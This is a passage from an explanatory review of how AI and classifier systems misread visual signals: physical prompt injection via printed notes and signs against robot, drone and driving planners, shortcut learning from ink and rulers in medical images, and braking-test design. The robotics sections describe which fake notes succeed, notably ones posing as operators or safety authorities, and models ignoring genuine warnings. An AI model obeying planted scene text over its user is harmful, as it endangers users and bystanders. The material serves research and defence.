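shift = similarity to the cue's plan − similarity to the user's plan,

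and the model counted as following the cue if the shift was above zero. This is a fairly crude test, because a plan that leans slightly towards the cue counts the same as one that follows it completely.

Most of the models could read the captions, with detection rates above 80%, but they seldom changed their plans in response. The table shows the share of cues each model followed, with and without the team's defence.

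| Model | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, with defence | Misleading, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 8.0% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.0% | 1.5% | 90.0% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5.0% | 3.0% | 91.0% | 2.3% |
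| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 resisted every misleading cue, but it also ignored about 96% of the helpful ones. In a test with only misleading text, it would have ranked as the safest of the four commercial models. GPT-4o was the best at distinguishing helpful cues from misleading ones, though it still missed about a third of the helpful ones.

These rates seem to describe image editing, because several match that task's results elsewhere in the paper. Chang and colleagues give the rates for the robot task only in charts. They report that the robot task was the more vulnerable of the two, and that most models responded more to misleading cues than to helpful ones.

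The paper's prose and table also disagree about Claude. According to the prose, Claude was one of the exceptions that responded more to helpful cues in image editing, but in the table it is the only model that did the opposite. The broad finding that most models read the text and then planned as if it were not there is more reliable than any ranking of the models.

More emphatic wording did not help GPT-4o tell helpful cues from misleading ones. In one comparison, it raised the model's response to helpful cues from 56% to 65% and to misleading cues from 8% to 19%. Sign makers use words such as "warning" because they get people's attention, and a false notice can use the same words.

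Newer models have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the others tested, but nobody appears to have published the same test on them. Chang and colleagues suggest that as models perceive more, they respond more to both kinds of cue. If so, newer models will need better judgement as well as better perception. But seven models is a small sample for a trend, and GPT-5 doesn't fit it, since it read the captions well but responded to almost none of them.

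### The wet-paint test and the defence

Chang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. A user asked it to box a toy rabbit, and a handwritten note warned that the paint was not dry. The unprotected system ignored the note and planned to move the rabbit. In another trial, the team placed a picture containing the irrelevant word "stop" nearby, and the system raised a false safety alert and refused a reasonable request.

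The team's defence handled both situations correctly. It splits the decision into three steps, each a separate call to the model:

1. The observing step lists all the text and symbols in the image, without acting on them.
2. The judging step compares this list with the user's instruction and decides whether the text is a legitimate constraint or a distraction.
3. The planning step follows the text if the judgement was "helpful", and otherwise follows the user and disregards the text.

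Some models need both added steps. With only the observing step, Gemini followed 36% of misleading cues, up from 5.5%, because the system pointed it to text without helping it decide how to respond. With only the judging step, Gemini followed almost no helpful cues. For GPT-4o, the judging step alone worked nearly as well as the full defence.

Chang and colleagues report that the defence preserved more than 95% of helpful cues for most models and cut misleading ones to an average of about 2.5%. Their table shows preservation rates above 95% for four of the seven models, about 90% for two, and only 38% for DeepSeek. The defence was much weaker against invisible pixel changes that the team computed with full access to a model, and 34% to 56% of these still worked. This weakness matters less for a robot that looks at printed signs than for a program that accepts uploaded pictures.

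A bigger reason for caution is that the helpful cues were mostly prohibitions and the misleading ones were mostly new tasks. A judging step that obeyed every "do not" and rejected every "do this instead" would score very well, but it would fail on a false prohibition or a genuine notice telling the robot to do something, such as use another door. The team also wrote separate instructions for each application, so a robot that moves between a kitchen, a street and a hospital might need several sets of rules and a way to choose between them.

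### False notices on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested false notices of several kinds, including prohibitions, in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a table with toy fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. Every photograph included a printed note on the table. Twenty of the notes were misleading, and one was a harmless greeting for comparison.

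With three layouts, three versions of the user's command and ten repeats, this came to 5,670 trials. The misleading notes caused the intended error in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused an error of this kind. The repeats used the same photograph and command, so each model's 1,800 trials with misleading notes covered 180 different situations.

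Notes that looked like ordinary labels for a basket or work area never worked on any model. Notes that appeared to come from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. GPT-4o followed 80% of these notes even when the user named both the item and the basket. Notes that changed the sorting rule worked only when the user's command had stated a rule, perhaps because there was then a rule to revise.

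The models also wrote short explanations of their plans. Samarakoon and colleagues used these to split the success rate into two parts:

share of notes obeyed = share mentioned × share of mentioned notes obeyed.

| Model | Notes mentioned | Mentioned notes obeyed | All notes obeyed | Told to ignore text | With a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
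| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini obeyed the notes at similar overall rates, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mentioned fewer notes but obeyed most of those it mentioned, while Gemini mentioned more and rejected more. This difference affects the choice of remedy. With an instruction to ignore text in the scene, Gemini made almost no errors, but GPT-4o still obeyed 6.7% of the notes.

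In the last column, a separate call to the same model checked the plan against the user's command. Another defence painted over all the text before the model received the image, which reduced every model's rate to zero. None of the three defences made the models worse at sorting, but the task didn't require them to read. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences could cause trouble with warehouse shelves, food packaging or medicine labels.

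The experiment included no genuine warnings, so the results can't show whether Qwen is good at judging notices or just inclined to ignore them. Some of the "attacks" are also debatable. For example, a note might indicate that the correct basket was out of service or unsafe. A new employee who found it might well obey it, or at least ask someone. The researchers counted obedience as a failure because they knew the note was false, but neither the model nor the employee could know that from the note alone.

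### Drones and cars that follow signs

A vehicle that trusts a misleading sign could hurt someone. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on systems that used GPT-4o or the open model InternVL to choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, find a police car from the air, or decide how a car should drive. They designed the signs with one set of images and tested them on others. They also printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car while another vehicle blocked its way. The table gives the share of images in which the model chose the wrong answer the sign was meant to produce.

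| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |

InternVL often chose the same wrong answer without a sign, so its results are less dramatic than they look. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of that answer by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o very rarely chose the wrong answer without a sign, so the signs clearly caused most of its errors.

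GPT-4o's explanations for the robot car's decisions show that it recognised the vehicle ahead and that driving forward might cause a collision, but still chose to proceed because a sign suggested that it was safe. The model perceived both the danger and the sign correctly but gave the sign more weight, so this was clearly a decision failure.

In a simulated flight with two roofs, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. With a misleading sign on the roof with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs. The model saw many views of the roof as the drone approached, unlike in a test on single photographs, but the extra views did not correct the mistake. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, likewise report attack success rates above 80% for printed text on a real ground vehicle.

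These rates are much higher than those for the plain captions in Chang and colleagues' tests, partly because Burbano and colleagues searched by computer for signs that worked. In the landing images, plain signs misled GPT-4o only 26% of the time, compared with 73% for the refined signs. In the police-car task, the plain signs did almost as well as the refined ones. The tasks also left more for the model to decide. A user who asks for a safe roof has not said which one, so a sign about safety seems to answer the question.

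Evidence from models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements partly supports the same conclusion. In *LIBERO-VIFO*, Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models in simulation, using text, symbols, gestures and signs as visual cues. When the user's instruction conflicted with the cue, no model completed the cue's task. When there was no instruction, the models completed it in 32% to 60% of trials.

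But some of that second result may be guesswork based on the objects on the table. The model OpenVLA-OFT completed 60% of the tasks without an instruction, but none when explicitly told to follow the cue. If it had been reading the cues in the first case, it's hard to believe it would have failed every task in the second.

The team also told a real robot arm to stack cups and put a note reading "stop" in view. The arm carried on stacking. Qian and colleagues count this as correct because the user had not authorised the note. In a workshop, though, a colleague might have put up a note like that because someone's hand was in the way.

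Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but do not test any. They argue that requiring proof of identity can work in a home, where a device might accept orders only from the people who live there. It fails on a public street or in a disaster area, where a stranger may have the most important warning. A digital proof of origin could help with permanent signs, but not with a handwritten notice about wet paint.

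### Understanding what a warning means

Published tests of vision-language models on hazard pictograms, such as the flame and the skull on chemical containers, are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from tests on other signs. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested general-purpose models on complex traffic signs. The best one, InternVL3-78B, described 68% of them correctly without special training. It was right on 75% of lane signs, 62% of notices and 56% of direction signs.

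These figures are weak evidence of how well models read a skull on a bottle, which is a much simpler picture than a sign showing five lanes. Models are more likely to struggle with what a pictogram implies than with recognizing it. A model may name a flame correctly and still not work out that the bottle shouldn't stand next to a stove. *SafeGesture* (2026) reports a similar gap with hand signals, where GPT-4o named 98% of gestures correctly but gave the right safety meaning for only 53%.

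Miki and colleagues tested several models on 12 photographs of warning and instruction signs, measuring how well the area each model marked as risky overlapped with the correct area on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.91 and GPT-4o scored 0.79. The small model Gemma 3 4B scored only 0.52, although it did about as well as the larger models on ordinary terrain. Small models could often read a sign such as "do not step" but didn't connect it to the wooden pallet it was on. This matters for robots that have to work without an internet connection, since they often run small models.

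The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the same photographs. When the researchers erased the specific instructions and left only words such as "danger", it still scored 0.84, apparently by inferring the hazard from barriers and other nearby objects. This is encouraging because many real signs don't specify the danger. However, the researchers used only twelve photographs and did not test whether the model would reject a false sign.

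A robot also has to notice the sign in time and remember it. The ETH robot consulted its VLM only every ten seconds, so it could have walked past a sign between two checks. The team added a separate detector that stopped the robot whenever a sign came into view. The robot also carried short notes from one check to the next. Without them, the VLM marked the path as dangerous while the construction sign was in view but stopped doing so soon afterwards.

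A vision-language model can miss a sign in plain view. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a model was supposed to set safety limits for a robot in a room with a wet-floor sign. It did so in four of five trials. In the other trial, it listed the bin and the table as obstacles, did not mention the sign, and described the floor as safe to cross.

### From staged scenes to homes and workplaces

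In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers placed one clear notice in the camera's view. Real kitchens have text on packaging, calendars and fridge magnets, and real workshops have old notices that nobody has taken down. A wet-paint sign may be genuine but three days out of date. None of the experiments included outdated signs, which are probably more common than deliberately deceptive ones.

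The ETH robot was tested on both a staged course and a real one, which is rare. In a single run on the campus, it obeyed construction signs that the team had put up. On a 10 km mountain hike near Zermatt, it walked without help 97% of the time, but both major interventions happened at real construction sites. At one of them, the VLM correctly identified a fence as dangerous, which would have counted as a success in a test of the VLM alone. But the software that should have located the fence in the image failed to find it, and the robot walked into the fence.

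A model's answers about a hazard are a poor guide to what it will do. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested agents controlled by vision-language models in 91 simulated household scenes that each contained a hazard. Most agents recognised the risk when asked, but few refused to carry out the dangerous task. In about half of the harmful runs, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. The simulator couldn't show fire or breakage, so the researchers checked only whether the agent had created the dangerous situation.

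A robot's written explanations may be more useful to supervisors for catching errors caused by words than errors caused by pictures. In the sorting experiment, the models mentioned the note in 99.9% of the trials in which it misled them. But *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) found that simple shapes, colours and icons can change how VLMs behave on unrelated tasks, and that the models don't reliably report this influence.

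The rates from deliberate attacks probably overstate how often ordinary text would mislead a robot at home. Neither the friendly greeting nor the plain basket labels in the sorting experiment misled any model, and most household text is similarly harmless. Ignored warnings may be the more common problem. Suppose a robot meets 100 genuine warnings for every misleading notice. At the rates in Chang and colleagues' table, a system like GPT-4o would ignore 35 of the warnings and one like GPT-5 about 96, while neither would be likely to obey the misleading notice. The ratio is invented and the rates come from image editing, but ignored warnings would remain the bigger problem unless false notices were much more common or did far more damage.

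Mistakes in reading signs could do more damage in a public place, where strangers can put up signs and a vehicle can injure people. A robot arm that meets a surprising notice can usually stop and ask its user, though this may annoy the user. A drone making an emergency landing has no time to ask, and a robotaxi that stops for every odd sign will block the street. The same model might therefore be good enough for a kitchen but unsafe on a road, even if it made the same mistakes in both.

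## Ink marks and side labels on medical images

Medical images sometimes contain notes from one clinician to another. A clinician may circle a suspicious mole in purple surgical ink so that a colleague looks at the right one, and a radiographer places a small "L" or "R" beside the patient so that nobody treats the wrong lung. The ink stands out against skin, and people read it as a comment on the image. A vision-language model can at least process a mark as a note and either follow or disregard it. A classifier trained only on images and diagnoses has no category for notes, so it may treat the ink as part of the disease.

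### The same moles with and without ink

The best-known test of this is *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2019). The study used a melanoma classifier that was approved in Europe as a medical device. It had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified, specially lit photographs of the skin.

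The team photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas and 107 benign, first without and then with gentian violet ink on the skin. Afterwards, they cropped the ink out of the marked pictures by hand. The table gives the results as counts. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign mole, so guessing would give 0.5.

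| Picture | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

With ink, the classifier's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it flags, rose from 95.7% to 100%. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly clears, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. For 100 benign moles, that means about 54 false alarms instead of 16. If a clinic examined five melanomas along with those 100 moles, roughly one alarm in four would be right without ink, and one in twelve with it.

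Ink generally raised the scores, which pushed one more melanoma and 41 more benign moles over the threshold. The perfect sensitivity therefore doesn't show that the model became better at telling melanomas from benign moles. If ink had raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not have changed. The AUC fell, so ink must also have raised the scores of some benign moles above those of some melanomas.

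The classifier made even fewer false alarms on the cropped pictures than on the ones without ink. Something around the moles other than the ink may have been misleading it, or it may have worked better when the mole filled more of the frame.

The same group (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) then tested rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 130 moles and ran the pictures through a commercial product, Moleanalyzer-pro. Without a bar, the product's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the bars cut this to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means the product flagged every benign mole as suspicious.

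Only two of the bars significantly reduced the AUC, so with at least two of the four harmful bars, the product still ranked the moles about as well as before. A higher threshold might have restored much of the specificity in those cases, but a clinic would need to know which threshold to use with each bar. At the lowest AUC, 0.520, no threshold would have helped much.

### How a mark becomes part of a diagnosis

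Researchers call this shortcut learning. Like the road-sign classifiers, a medical image classifier can use any feature that predicts the label in its training images, even if that feature has no medical meaning.

Suppose a training set has 200 melanomas and 800 benign moles, and that ink appears on 60 of the melanomas and 40 of the benign moles. A mole with ink has a 60% chance of being a melanoma, compared with 20% for the whole set. Ink is also easy to learn, because a purple line looks much the same in every picture while melanomas vary widely. Suppose a clinic then uses a classifier trained on this set, and inks every mole before photographing it. The ink there doesn't help distinguish melanomas from benign moles, but the classifier still raises every score.

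Rulers get into the data in a similar way. As *CAMEO* (2026) explains, clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler is associated with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. A conventional test won't reveal the shortcut either, because developers usually test on pictures set aside from their own data, where the ruler predicts cancer just as well as it did in training.

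The 2019 experiment did not prove that this was the cause. The paper suggested that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training set, but it reported no count. The classifier might also have mistaken purple ink for the blue-white veil that is a sign of melanoma. A controlled experiment in *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives better evidence for the general mechanism. The researchers inserted an image of a microscope lens into skin pictures at set rates and trained a network on them. The more often they inserted it, the more the network relied on it to identify melanoma.

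### Side markers and hospitals

A model can use the side markers on X-rays as a shortcut, even though left and right have nothing to do with the diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

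Part of this difference was real, because most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility.

Hospitals also make images differently. Metal side markers often differed between sites, and a network trained to identify the hospital learned to use them. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. In the pooled data, a pneumonia model could therefore use the style of an "L" to infer that a patient came from a hospital where a third of the images were positive.

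Knowing the hospital is worth a lot. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two large collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, puts a random pair in the right order 73% of the time and ties 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half,

AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86.

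Zech and colleagues measured a score of 0.861 for this rule. Their model, trained on images from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's when each set was tested alone. The pooled score was higher because it included pairs of images from different hospitals, where recognising the hospital is nearly enough to rank the pair correctly. On images from Indiana, the model scored 0.815.

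To test the explanation, the team built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
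| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as at its training hospitals when the rates were equal. With unequal rates, it appeared to improve at the training hospitals but did worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its individual figures are imprecise, but the gap between the last two columns is hard to explain without the hospital cue.

It is unknown how much of this was due to the side markers. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the marker would have left the other cues, such as differences in image processing.

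Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans perfectly, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found only later, by going through the images by hand, that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text.

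### Do newer models still react?

Marks such as ink affect some image classifiers, although most of the recent evidence comes from research models, not products in clinics. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) used an image generator to add one kind of mark at a time to skin pictures, creating matched pairs. The study's classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artefacts.

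Models that take both text and images can have the same weakness. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the visual concepts that made the open model OpenFlamingo more likely to call a lesion malignant. Two of the top concepts were labelled "tattoo" and "purpura", but the pictures that best matched them showed blue or purple ink. When the team added purple dots to computer-generated pictures of skin, the model's malignancy score rose.

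The effect depended on the prompt. When the team put example cases before the question, the dots no longer affected the score on light skin but still raised it on dark skin. A hospital could therefore test a model with one prompt, find no problem, and then introduce one by rewording the prompt. OpenFlamingo is a small model from 2023, and the method needs access to a model's inner workings, so the result can't be extended to the leading commercial models.

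The evidence on current X-ray models is less clear. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied how a medical image model's confidence developed from layer to layer. On one Spanish collection, the pattern looked like a shortcut. But the images from one make of scanner also had an "R" in the corner, so they couldn't tell whether the model was responding to the letter or to the scanner. Only four test images in that group showed the disease in question, a collapsed lung.

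Pedersen and colleagues also looked at chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. An earlier model had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. For MedCLIP, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812. This smaller gap is encouraging, but some of the drain labels were wrong, including three of the five that the team checked by eye. A model that relies on drains to detect a collapsed lung will do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet. As Zech and colleagues point out, such a model could work equally well at every hospital and still be of little use.

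No one appears to have published a repeat of the ink or ruler tests on a recent version of Moleanalyzer-pro. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested it on 373 suspicious lesions at two Australian clinics and found a sensitivity of 63.2% and a specificity of 53.7%, both well below the European and American results. But these were hard cases, because the doctors had selected lesions that already worried them and none of the invasive melanomas was thicker than 1 mm, so marks need not have contributed to the low figures.

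### Cropping, cleaning and retraining

The easiest remedy is to photograph the mole before marking it. The 2019 team advised clinics to keep ink out of pictures meant for a classifier, and Winkler and colleagues gave similar advice about scale bars. This doesn't fix the pictures already in training sets. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) checked the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a public collection that many researchers train on, and found ink in 621, rulers in 3,445, and dark corners, which come from the round lens, in 9,187.

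Cropping worked very well in the 2019 experiment, but Jin and Ghassemi found that classifiers trained on whole images did better than those trained on the lesion alone. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2019 experiment cropped images for a finished product, while Jin and Ghassemi changed the images used for training. The skin around a lesion may also contain useful information. Or the whole-image classifiers may have scored higher partly because the benchmark images contain shortcuts, and if so, their advantage would shrink in a new clinic.

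Another option is to erase only the marks. Wegley and colleagues have published outlines of the ink, rulers, hairs and dark corners so that developers can do this, but they have not yet measured whether erasing them makes a classifier more reliable. Software must also fill the erased areas with plausible skin, and it cannot recover the parts of a lesion that ink covers.

Changing how a model is trained has produced the best measured results so far. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that a melanoma model gave weight to rulers and plasters. Removing the responsible parts of the network and retraining it on altered pictures each improved its ordinary accuracy, but only retraining significantly reduced the influence of the marks. *From What to How* (2025) reports a similar success with background colour. Adding a red tint cut one model's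 accuracy on melanomas by 20.6%, but only by 5.1% after the model was trained with random variations in that colour signal.

Developers may be reluctant to use such remedies, because removing a shortcut can make a model look worse. In the pneumonia experiment, equal disease rates lowered the AUC at the two training hospitals from as much as 0.899 to 0.739. The lower figure was more accurate, but a buyer comparing advertised figures would choose the model with the higher one.

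### Marks worth keeping

Some marks carry information that the rest of the picture lacks. In a rare condition called dextrocardia, the heart points to the right side of the chest. Without a side marker, an X-ray of this condition can look like a flipped X-ray of an ordinary chest. A magnified photograph doesn't by itself show how large a mole is, so a ruler in the picture gives doctors a measurement they consider when they look for melanoma. *GraphDerm* (2025) describes software that finds the ruler in a skin picture and uses it to work out the scale.

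Ink on a skin image often indicates that a doctor was worried about the mole. A classifier that uses the ink might be more accurate in a clinic where doctors mark only suspicious moles. But the doctor wants a second opinion, which is worth little if it partly repeats the doctor's own suspicion.

Developers can keep the useful information in a mark by extracting it separately. For example, software could measure the mole against the ruler, crop the ruler out, and give the classifier the size as a number. The shortcut could still return if doctors measured only the moles that worried them, because the presence of a number would then predict cancer. To prevent this, the clinic would have to measure every mole.

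## How to test machines and shared spaces

A clinic can photograph every mole before anyone marks it, but nobody can control a street that way. People wear the clothes they own, and road crews use the cones they have. Either machines have to work with existing signals, or someone has to change the signals to suit both machines and people. The US automatic braking rule has the most detailed official test of these brakes in American law, but it leaves out nearly all of these signals.

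### The standard mannequin

Testers can't drive cars at real people, so they need a substitute that looks like a person to every sensor a car might use. SAE International's *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (J3116, 2023) covers one adult and one child mannequin for systems with cameras, lidar or radar. Each type of sensor adds requirements. For example, Haran and Chien worked out how much infrared light a mannequin should reflect to resemble a person in lidar data.

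The US braking rule has its own mannequin specification, which follows the international standard ISO 19206-2 instead of J3116. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, the adult mannequin represents an average-sized man and has moving legs. It has black hair but no eyes, nose, mouth or ears. Its torso and arms are black and its legs are blue, much like the black shirt and blue trousers in the IIHS night rating.

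A high-visibility vest would violate this specification, because the torso would no longer be black. Reflective bands would probably also exceed the infrared limits, which apply to the mannequin's whole surface. The dummy car in the same regulation has reflective sheeting on its rear reflectors and part of its tail lamps, but all of its tests take place in daylight, when headlamps have little effect on how it looks.

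A fixed mannequin makes results repeatable, which is the regulation's stated aim. If each laboratory chose its own clothing, a carmaker could attribute a failed test to the clothes. Kidd and Spivey argue that a fixed mannequin may also encourage narrow design. A developer who knows the exact outline and colours in the test can improve a car's score without improving how it responds to people who look different. They recommend that testing organisations add outfits that change both the mannequin's shape and how conspicuous it is. Results can remain repeatable if the standard specifies each outfit precisely.

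Nobody has shown that carmakers design for the mannequin. Transport Canada's tests only partly fit the idea, because hats, bags and umbrellas often affected braking but clothing colour did not.

### What the US braking rule leaves out

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), known as FMVSS 127, requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of several petitions to reconsider the rule, but the changes mainly clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one test. A carmakers' trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

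Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the federal automatic emergency braking mandate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) announces a proposal to move that date to September 2031. The headline is premature because the extension is still only proposed, and the public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA's administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to all road users.

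IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have already fitted automatic brakes to almost all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) sold in the United States. The rule would add a minimum standard for how well the brakes work.

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car traveling at any speed from 10 to 60 km/h to avoid an adult mannequin that crosses from the right in the dark, with low beams and again with high beams. Slowing down before a collision isn't enough. The standard is demanding in this respect, but its test conditions exclude most of the situations in which signals have failed.

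| | What the rule tests | Failures outside those conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Black top, blue trousers | Two cars never slowed for reflective strips |
| Light | At least 2,000 lux or at most 0.2 lux | The Honda CR-V missed a reflective jacket at 10 and 20 lux |
| Child pedestrian | Daylight only | Nearly all of ADAC's cars missed a child in reflective clothes and a school bag |
| Vehicle ahead | Daylight only, no flashing lights | Detectors lost confidence in a car with emergency lights on |
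| Surroundings | No overhead signs, and no other objects within 7.4 m of the car's path unless the test calls for them | Glare from a stop sign hid a mannequin from a lidar |

The rule requires no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, and street-lit crossings fall well within that range. Reflective clothing made the CR-V's braking worse in this kind of lighting.

The rule also limits false braking, but it tests for this only by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars. A car trained to brake for every bright band could pass both tests and still brake for roadside posts. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking as part of its proposal, but none of the changes it has announced would add reflective clothing, flashing lights or unusual signs to the tests.

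Euro NCAP introduced new protocols in 2026. ADAC's results show that a car can do well in a night test with dark clothing and still fail one with reflective clothing. Makers of factory laser scanners, by contrast, can already buy test targets in black, white and retroreflective material.

### A paired test

To measure how a signal affects a machine, testers should run the same scene with and without it, changing nothing else. They should repeat the pair at several distances and light levels, including street lighting, and with several systems. Results should be reported separately for each system, because AAA's combined totals for four cars barely changed even though the Honda Accord stopped responding altogether.

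AAA's test was close to this design, but it didn't randomize the order of the runs. For each lighting condition, the team finished the runs in plain clothing before changing the mannequin into high-visibility clothing. Any gradual change during the evening, such as dew forming on the windscreen, could therefore look like an effect of the clothes. Random order would prevent this. Changing a mannequin's clothes between runs is slow, but testers could dress two identical mannequins, one in each outfit, and swap them.

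Testing a third outfit, a vest with its reflective bands covered in matt tape, would help to explain the result, because the vest's cut and fluorescent colour would stay the same. If a car braked for the taped vest but not for the uncovered one, its problem would be with reflection specifically.

Tests also need scenes in which the car should *not* respond, such as a vest hanging on a fence or a picture containing the word "stop". Without these scenes, a system could get a perfect score by stopping for everything.

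Counting only collisions discards much of the data from each run. In AAA's daylight tests, the Toyota Camry avoided the mannequin in all ten runs, so the collision counts show no effect of clothing. But the car started braking at an average distance of 12.9 m for high-visibility clothing and 12.3 m for plain clothing, with very little overlap between the two sets. The difference is too small to matter much on the road, but it shows that measuring where braking starts can reveal effects that don't appear in collision counts.

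Recording the distance left between car and mannequin also shows how narrowly the car avoided a collision. At night, with the mannequin in plain clothing, the Camry stopped 1.4 to 2.1 m short. The Tesla Model 3 avoided the mannequin in four of five runs, but by only 26 to 46 cm. Both results count as avoided collisions, although the Tesla might well have hit the mannequin on a wet road.

### How many runs are enough

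A few clean runs prove surprisingly little. If a system fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

95% upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
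|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero, but they show how much reliability a test can establish. The Camry's five clean night runs with high-visibility clothing, for example, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Kidd and Spivey's rule of stopping after two clear results in a row finds failures efficiently, but two good runs are almost no evidence of reliability. The US rule doesn't set a number of runs, although a single collision counts as a failure and NHTSA may choose any speed in the range.

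A comparison between two outfits often needs fewer runs. At night, the Accord responded in three of five runs with one outfit and none of five with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. If AAA had made ten runs with each outfit and the rates had stayed the same, six responses against none would have given a p-value of about 0.01.

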